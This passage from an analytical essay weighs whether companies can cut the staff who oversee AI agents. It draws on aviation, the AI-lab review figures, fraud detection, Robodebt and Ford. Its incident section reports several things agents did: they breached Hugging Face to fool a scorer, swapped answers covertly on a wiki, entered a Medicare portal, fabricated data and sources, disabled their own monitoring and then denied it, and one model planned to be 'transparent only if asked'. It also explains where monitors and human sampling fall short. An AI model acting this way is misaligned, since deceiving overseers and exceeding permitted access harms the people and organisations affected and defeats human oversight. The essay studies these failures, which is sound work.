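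Earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and often hadn't followed the procedure, but their aircraft had stayed close to their intended paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concluded from this that the risk was under control. A company could be falsely reassured in the same way by a few easy recoveries, for example if its AI payment agents failed twice on quiet days and the remaining staff coped.

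In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of flight AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by acting sooner on known risks, including blocked airspeed tubes and inadequate pilot training.

The lack of practice carries over well to an office, but the shock and confusion in the cockpit don't, because a finance director who switches off an AI agent has days to think. Like the co-pilots, the director's remaining staff would be attempting the hardest version of the job for the first time. They might have approved plenty of invoices by hand, but never thousands in a week with suppliers threatening to stop deliveries.

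### Flying became safer anyway

Airline flying became far safer during the decades when automation spread through cockpits. Better engines, air traffic control and training also contributed, but the fading of pilots' skills clearly didn't outweigh these gains. Loss of control in flight remains one of the leading causes of accidents, as the FAA said in a notice quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, but accidents of all kinds are now rare. An employer could reasonably argue that fewer everyday errors justify having staff who are somewhat out of practice in an emergency.

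But airlines achieved this record with trained pilots on board. They automated most of the flying, and regulators made them keep training the crew. The record is therefore good evidence for giving experts better machines, but much weaker evidence for removing the experts or keeping two of them to read summaries.

People in aviation also learn from failures because the failures are easy to notice. When the speed readings disagreed on Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and a warning sounded, and nobody could overlook the crash that followed. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, and investigators used them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second. BEA made 41 safety recommendations over the whole investigation, including regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude.

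A misaligned AI agent could interfere with this kind of learning. If the payment agents falsify their delivery checks, a failure looks like a success and nobody investigates. An autopilot doesn't behave better when somebody is testing it, so thousands of safe flights are good evidence about the next one. But a patient misaligned system, as in Christiano's account, would have an excellent record until it failed.

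The contrast has exceptions. The stall warning on Flight 447 misled the crew even though it had no hidden goal, and many misaligned agents will probably be too clumsy to hide what they have done. A company that keeps its warehouse records where the payment agents can't edit them also has something like a flight recorder. Aviation's experience is more reassuring when such records cover more of the agents' work.

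## Figures from AI companies: how much people still check

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are automating much of their own research, and both have published figures on how much of the work and the checking people still do. They have probably delegated more to AI agents than almost any other employer, so their figures give an early view of heavy delegation. But the companies aren't typical employers, because their staff understand AI unusually well and some of them look for misalignment as their job.

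Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide the delegation of AI research into three stages. A company hands over work when agents write its code and run its experiments. It hands over review when AI systems check the agents' behaviour and the quality of their output. It hands over decisions when agents choose what to research, or approve steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as releasing a model. By late 2026, AI did most of the work and most of the safety review at both companies, but people still made the major decisions.

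### Who does the work

As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share as over 80% for May 2026 and in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leaders had earlier estimated more than 90%, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the November figure covers only merged code.

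The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how closely people directed the work, since an engineer might have specified every detail or only the goal. Anthropic therefore also grades its research and development tasks on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, agents do large parts of a task under close direction. At the next level, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In August 2026, AI led 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at or above the "AI collaborates" level. Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

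In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about releasing models to AI. The definition of AI-led work doesn't support this, because people still approve the results, and they later write that people keep the major decisions. But in about a quarter of the work, people probably no longer make the small decisions along the way, so they see less of how an agent reached its result.

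About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company has more than 3,500 employees, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so it had eight or nine agents per employee.

By OpenAI's count, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked until June 2026, as 龙 reported in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and by November for 5.7. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent could spend a whole workday on a mistake. Running time is more useful as a rough guide to how much there is to check, because mistaken work needs checking too.

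The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI still needs engineers for the complex inference work, so it has a practical reason to keep some of the expertise that oversight requires.

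### How much people read

A transcript is the record of what an agent did in a session. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one or two in every thousand. The total number of transcripts is therefore between

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million

and

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million

a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50. This is one flag in 2,000, or one transcript in every one to two million. Figures that OpenAI published in March 2026 imply that it sent between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions to people for review.

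Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. They also count only this dedicated safety review, not what employees see while working with their own agents.

Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends on how well the AI systems choose them. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show serious misbehaviour. If people read 50 of the flagged transcripts at random, they have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 20. If the AI systems rank the transcripts perfectly and people read the top 50, they see all 20. A company would report the same number of transcripts read in either case. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the AI summaries or the human review that follows them.

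Pistillo and colleagues worry about a sudden surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000, reading them all at the usual 50 a week would take 100 weeks. They acknowledge that a company could speed this up in an emergency. If each transcript took 15 minutes to read, for example, about 31 people working full-time could read all 5,000 in a week. Anthropic could surely spare 31 people, but they would need enough expertise to tell misbehaviour from ordinary confusion. Reading all of a normal week's flags at the same speed would take 625 people, so people can't replace the filter altogether.

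The surge might also be hard to spot. Anthropic's monitors already flag 100,000 transcripts a week, so another 5,000 would raise the total by only 5%. Somebody would have to notice that the new flags were unusually serious or came from the same group of agents.

### What employees see in their own work

The argument about replacing staff depends less on the 50 transcripts than on what employees notice while doing their jobs, where they can't read everything either. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read all their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. These tools may help people see problems they would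 otherwise miss, but people who rely on them see only what the tools show.

An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change is added. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had let all of these bugs through, so the AI reviewer caught some that people had not. But it still missed about two thirds of them, and these were ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to hide. Pistillo and colleagues also quote a warning, from a company's own report on a model, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

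*When AI builds itself* reports that the rate at which employees correct Claude or take over from it has fallen steadily for a year. The rate would fall if Claude made fewer mistakes, but also if employees noticed fewer of them. Anthropic prefers the first explanation and notes that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Much of the improvement is probably real, since Claude's scores on outside tests also rose. But misbehaviour that satisfied both the employee and the AI judge would still count as success.

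Sometimes people don't need to read the agents' work at all. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about how fluids flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A computer can check the result, as with other formal proofs, but the check doesn't reveal what else the agents did.

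### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over more review and more decisions because people increasingly slow everything else down. They base this on Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

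The slow steps that remain limit the overall speed, so the process can never be more than 1/(1 − p) times faster, however large s becomes.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours: 90 of work, 6 of review and 4 of decisions. Suppose also that AI does any part it is given 100 times as fast.

| What AI does | Total time | Compared with people alone | Share of time spent on human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
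| Nothing | 100 hours | same speed | 100% |
| Work | 10.9 hours | 9 times as fast | 92% |
| Work and review | 5 hours | 20 times as fast | 81% |
| Work, review and decisions | 1 hour | 100 times as fast | 0% |

At the start, handing review to AI would have saved about 6% of the project's time. Once AI does the work, handing over review cuts the remaining time by more than half. Handing over the last four hours of decisions then speeds the project up by another factor of five. The company now has far more to gain by not waiting for reviewers and decision-makers, even though they are no slower or less useful than before. If a competitor has stopped waiting, the company is under even more pressure to do the same.

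In Anthropic's own sessions, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person. In a ten-hour session, removing the waits would save eight hours, while making the agent twice as fast would save only one of the two hours it spends working.

The 80% probably overstates what a company would gain, though. Someone who runs several agents at once will leave most of them waiting, even if the delays hold up nothing important. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents also cost little compared with an idle airline crew or factory.

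Some steps are slow for reasons unrelated to people. Suppose the example project also needs 20 hours of computer time to run its experiments. Once AI does the work and the review, the project takes about 25 hours, and handing over decisions as well reduces this only to 21. 龙 reports that OpenAI expects computing power may become more of a constraint as others ease. A company limited by computing power would gain much less by removing its last human decision-makers.

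Estimates of the overall effect are uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. Anthropic thought this doubling would take roughly ten times the boost it was seeing.

Companies could also agree not to race. Anthropic expects that the figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would change if AI developers coordinated on slowing down. How much people check is therefore at least partly a choice, even if a single company finds it hard to choose differently from its rivals.

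### Engineers' worries about their skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 in-depth interviews. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the study, reports that participants worried that if they relied on Claude too much, they might lose the technical skills they needed to supervise it. One engineer said that when producing output is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

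Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators four decades earlier. The survey recorded worries and did not measure skills, so it can't show that skills had declined. But the people who raised this concern knew the tools well and worked for the company that sells them.

Usage data from the same study show that people were already stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of times a person gave input during a task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures describe an early stage of delegation.

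Engineers also took routine questions to Claude instead of colleagues, and traditional mentoring declined. *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described work before AI as an economy of small favours, and called each favour that Claude now does "a lost bid for human collaboration". The payments clerk who hears about missing pallets over lunch depends on the same kind of contact. But the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, partly because the company had grown. Staff may therefore be replacing some informal conversations with formal ones.

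One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Like Casner's pilots with faulty instruments, an engineer in this position knows that something is wrong but not what it is. The engineer could still stop the agents but might struggle to take over their work.

### What people still decide

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Tasks such as deciding what to do or whether to continue account for only a small part of the text its agents produce. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because approving a project may take one sentence. In the Claude Code trial, the analysts made all four choices themselves but usually chose what the agent preferred.

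An Anthropic project from April 2026 tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time. People had chosen the problem and how to score the answers, which gave them important control because the agents couldn't decide what counted as success. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so people still had to judge how much the high score meant.

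Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models to suggest another step. A Claude model that knew how each session turned out then judged the suggestions. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The improvement gives companies another reason to delegate more of these decisions, though it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly.

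An outside assessment supports the view that people still matter. According to Globaia's summary, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

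Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's stated goal is more limited. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not build its own successors without human oversight. These two statements show what the companies intend, but neither specifies how much a person must understand to count as supervising.

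### More employees, but less attention for each task

None of this has required Anthropic to shrink. The company tripled in size in a year and its technical workforce also grew, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the employment study. Some employees took on different work instead of losing their jobs. For example, a team that wrote short texts for the company's website gave that work to AI and began writing instructions and tests for Claude. A company that reassigns staff this way keeps people who know how the old work was done, at least for a while.

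Between early 2025 and 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. The number of junior technical employees would still have risen if the technical workforce grew by more than half. Anthropic may therefore have more juniors than before, but fewer for each senior employee who will eventually need replacing.

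Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the employment study, which Anthropic published shortly before an expected stock-market listing. A company that sells AI agents benefits from showing how much they can do, which is a reason to be cautious about the productivity figures, but less of a reason to doubt the admission that employees can't keep up with their agents' output.

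Headcount can therefore be a misleading guide to how much people still check. Code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose fivefold in six months, so each change probably gets much less human attention even though the company has more engineers. The same could happen in a payments department that kept all 100 clerks but used agents to process five times as many invoices. If each clerk's monthly chance of noticing the misbehaviour fell from 2% to 0.4%, the chance of correction in the invented model would drop from 94% to 85% with no dismissals. That is still far better than the 40% for a department with two people and no monitor.

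## Incident records: who noticed, and what happened next

Anthropic and OpenAI can read only a tiny share of what their agents do, so a lot depends on who happens to notice when something goes wrong. Public records of AI misbehaviour are recent and cover few cases. Records of human fraud are much better and give a baseline for how organisations discover wrongdoing that someone is trying to hide.

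### How organisations discover fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members worked on, in which people defrauded their own organisation. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

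The full share for staff is larger, because they also find fraud through checks they do as part of their jobs. Management review exposed 13% of cases, and examining documents and reconciling accounts exposed 5% each. If these checks and internal audit count as staff work, people inside the organisation noticed about 62% of the frauds. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed 3%.

This is good evidence that staff notice wrongdoing during ordinary work. But the 3% doesn't show that software is bad at noticing it, because some of these organisations probably had no such monitoring, and software that blocks a payment before the money leaves may prevent a fraud from ever becoming a case. The frauds that software did catch had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those that came out through a tip.

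A company that replaced its clerks would still get some tips, since about a third of them came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. An unpaid supplier will call whether or not the company has clerks, although somebody has to answer and understand the complaint. Payments to a sham supplier won't prompt such a call, because the supplier is part of the fraud.

Employees expose a smaller share of larger scandals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the SEC, the main US financial regulator, 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees pick up relevant information in their normal work, whereas a regulator has to go looking for it. For example, a payments clerk might hear about missing pallets over lunch.

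Still, somebody other than an employee exposed 83% of these frauds. One likely reason is that speaking up is risky. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Outside checkers can also get better at exposing fraud. After new standards in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding it, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%.

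People committed all these frauds, and people give themselves away in ways that AI agents don't. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but a payment agent won't show signs such as living beyond its means. However, investigators can search everything an agent has written, including much of its reasoning, which they can't do with a clerk.

### The Hugging Face breach

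In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and meant the agents to stay inside isolated computers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince the automated scorer that the answers were legitimate. Nobody had asked for any of this, so it is a clear case of misalignment.

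According to OpenAI's technical report, people at the company came across parts of the problem three times before the breach. By 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving one another messages. In late May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found the agents exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

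Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and it went down. Staff investigated the next day, found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' messages. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were leaving messages again.

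The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, as Dubach recounts, and announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at what their agents had been doing, and on 20 July they realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

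About eight weeks had passed since the internal team's first sighting. In the invented model of the payments department, the first report leads to correction if the company can still take the work back. At OpenAI, the first two sightings led to nothing, and after the third, staff repaired the damage and carried on. These staff were AI experts, and some had seen exactly the behaviour that mattered.

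In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings, and passed them on, contributed to the incident. It also had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning as they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' recognition of this kind of behaviour.

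Some agents refused to take part, including one that called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and left. These refusals suggest that AI agents can sometimes provide the kind of check that Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to lose when AI replaces their workers. The check was weak here because about 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack, and those that objected on the board were addressing other agents, not anyone who could end the test.

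Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. We have to rely on OpenAI for what staff saw in May and how they made the connection in July.

### A quiet wiki and a government portal

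OpenAI's agents had also been writing on other people's websites. DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 24 May, agents began using it to swap answers to timed research tasks. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

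Like the clerks, the moderator wasn't there to watch AI. Nine days was enough for the moderator to notice, probably because almost any new post stands out on such a quiet site. OpenAI's security staff had a much harder job, because unusual behaviour by agents is normal in a research lab.

But the moderator had no power to stop the agents, and could only delete pages much more slowly than they wrote them. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's own network began browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day, presumably because OpenAI ended it. That was almost three weeks after the moderator noticed the problem. There was one more flurry of edits at the start of July.

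Independent researchers, rather than OpenAI, told the public about the incident in early September. OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already described, and that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

That habit may also explain why the sightings before the Hugging Face breach had so little effect. If staff share the view that agents cheating on a test is an interesting finding and not an emergency, each report will probably get much the same response, however many people notice.

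News of the third incident took the longest to reach the people it affected. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on 10 September, 12 weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records.

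Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agents may have compromised three other government systems. Emails and text messages in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra. The agency apparently learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it, so for 12 weeks its staff had no chance to check what the agent had done.

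### A faster response, and the cases compared

An AI monitor did much better in another case at OpenAI. It flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the run ended after 2.5 hours. If the 2.5 hours count from the start of the behaviour, the last of Pistillo and colleagues' three delays, from review to fix, took at least 2 hours and 12 minutes, nearly 90% of the total.

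| Incident | Who noticed first | How long that took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving messages inside OpenAI | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | Repairs after an outage, but only briefly |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | About two days | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI stopped the tests a week later |
| German wiki | A volunteer moderator | Nine days | Probably OpenAI, 20 days after the moderator noticed |
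| Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI | Up to 12 weeks | Unclear |
| Run with an AI monitor | The monitor | Up to 15 minutes | The run ended after 2.5 hours |

This table can't show how often staff, outsiders or monitors catch a misbehaving agent, because it includes only a handful of cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. All of them involve OpenAI, but that doesn't mean other companies' agents behave better. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scheme for disclosing such cases is voluntary. Outsiders have also kept finding more. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes volunteers who found other sites that agents had used, within days of the report on the wiki.

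The record may also understate how many problems staff catch, because employees who spot one may simply fix it, while outside researchers tend to publish what they find.

OpenAI had plenty of expert staff throughout, so none of these incidents shows what happens after a company replaces them. The incidents do suggest that people are less reliable than they would have to be for the argument to hold. A smaller staff might have missed the early signs altogether, but the breach happened even though staff saw them.

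Some of the less serious cases that OpenAI disclosed in September closely resemble the false delivery checks by the hypothetical payment agents. A model that couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California made them up. Another model had worked out an answer on its own, but its instructions asked for a web source, so it fabricated one. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its later self to be "transparent only if asked" about a possible problem. The earliest of the fabricated sources dates from October 2025, so the public heard about this behaviour almost a year after it began.

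According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, and one of these agents falsely denied it. These cases are enough to support the premise that some agents are misaligned and that some of them conceal it, although disclosed cases can only include those where concealment failed.

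### Staff who spoke up

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much more harmful example of an organisation ignoring its own staff. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a simple automated calculation rather than AI agents. The government wanted to recover money from welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Staff had previously looked into suspicious cases themselves, but Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and treated any mismatch with what the person had reported as a likely debt.

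Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. The calculation therefore treated them as earning $1,000 in each fortnight they were on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and they received a demand to repay benefits they were entitled to.

Someone who had handled these cases by hand would easily see the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that some staff did see it and raised concerns, but their superiors overruled them. Government lawyers had also warned before the scheme began that averaging income this way didn't fit the law. The government didn't give up the method until November 2019, when it faced a court challenge.

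The Robodebt system did what senior officials wanted, so it wasn't misaligned in the sense used here. It is evidence that the value of keeping clerks depends on whether managers listen to them. An organisation that overrules its staff whenever they object loses little protection by replacing them. The objections to Robodebt later helped the commission establish what officials had known. An AI monitor's flags could leave a similar record if the organisation keeps them.

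Staff may also keep quiet if they see colleagues lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

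The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, and an outside evaluator can't do much unless staff speak to it frankly. But other employees don't know the full story either, and some will probably decide that raising a concern isn't worth the risk.

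Formal channels may make that decision easier. In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report it and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with such channels probably also have better controls in general, which may explain part of the difference. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, but a department that has shrunk to two people may have no supervisor left who understands the work.

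### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's first attempt to stop everything connected with the Hugging Face breach was incomplete. The company began ending the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had missed. In August the company also paused some training of models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold.

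OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, the most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

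The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in the case that took 2.5 hours, most of the delay came before the order or in carrying it out. OpenAI has also tried to speed up the decision. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If the rule had covered the 2.5-hour case, and the monitor had alerted staff as soon as it flagged the behaviour, they would have been expected to pause the run within about 45 minutes of the start.

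OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without a human decision. That would remove the slowest step, and nobody would have to persuade a manager. But stopping an agent would then depend on the monitor, so an agent it missed would carry on. Even a quick stop can come after some of the harm is done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's monitor reviews actions asynchronously, so an agent may already have acted by the time the monitor steps in.

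The September pause is good evidence that a company can still stop some of its most advanced AI work, even when stopping is expensive and its competitors carry on. But OpenAI was pausing the development of new models, which is easier to delay for 11 days than payments to suppliers. Its staff could presumably still use existing agents, so the pause didn't test whether they could manage without them.

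## Case reports and surveys: taking work back from machines

OpenAI's pause didn't require people to take over the agents' work, but other organisations have had to bring people back after relying too heavily on machines or cutting staff too soon. This took anywhere from hours to years. As far as anyone knows, none of the machines was misaligned, so these cases are mainly evidence about the last step of correction, taking work back.

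### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had brought in 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality systems fell short. Some outlets presented this as a case of AI replacing workers and then failing at their jobs. Bradley's *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (2026) describes a fairly quick reversal. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, also presents the replacement as fact.

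According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. Neither man said, in the remarks that reporters quoted, that Ford had dismissed engineers to make room for AI.

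Ford's (2026) written account of its quality programme, published the day after that call, mentions "roughly 300 veteran engineers" but doesn't connect their hiring with AI. A later statement, quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, gives the number as more than 350 and describes the engineers as "internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left Ford. Many of the others were former employees, and the rest came from suppliers and other carmakers.

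The dates don't fit a quick reversal either. Ford hired the veteran engineers over three years, so the hiring must have started around 2023. Its camera inspection system grew out of a partnership with IBM that began in 2020, according to WardsAuto (2026). The large rollout that Bradley blames for the trouble came in 2025, about two years after the hiring began.

The reasons Ford was short of experts are less clear. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that experienced people left before they could pass on what they knew to the automated systems, and that Poon was vague about why they had gone. Carscoops blames a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs and was meant to reduce bureaucracy. The most likely explanation is that Ford lost much of its expertise for ordinary business reasons and then expected AI to make up for the loss.

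On that reading, Ford is poor evidence that AI drives experts out, but fairly good evidence that an organisation can lose know-how it needs and not realise for years. Such losses can also happen without AI. An editor's note in The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* describes something similar at Chrysler, where many veterans left during its financial crises without writing down enough of their methods. Chrysler also encouraged people to change departments every two years, so few of those who stayed became specialists.

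### What Ford took back

The veterans run compulsory weekly reviews of designs that haven't yet reached the factory, looking for parts that might fail. They also train junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Carscoops gives the example of Samuel Matt, whose team discovered during testing that part of a manual tailgate on a new version of the Explorer didn't work. Ford has freed these engineers from daily production schedules. For those it promoted from within, the main change may have been having time to use knowledge they already had.

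Ford kept the AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company now has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, up from 900 in late 2025. When a camera picks up a loose hose or electrical connection, the system alerts a worker, who can fix it before the part moves down the line.

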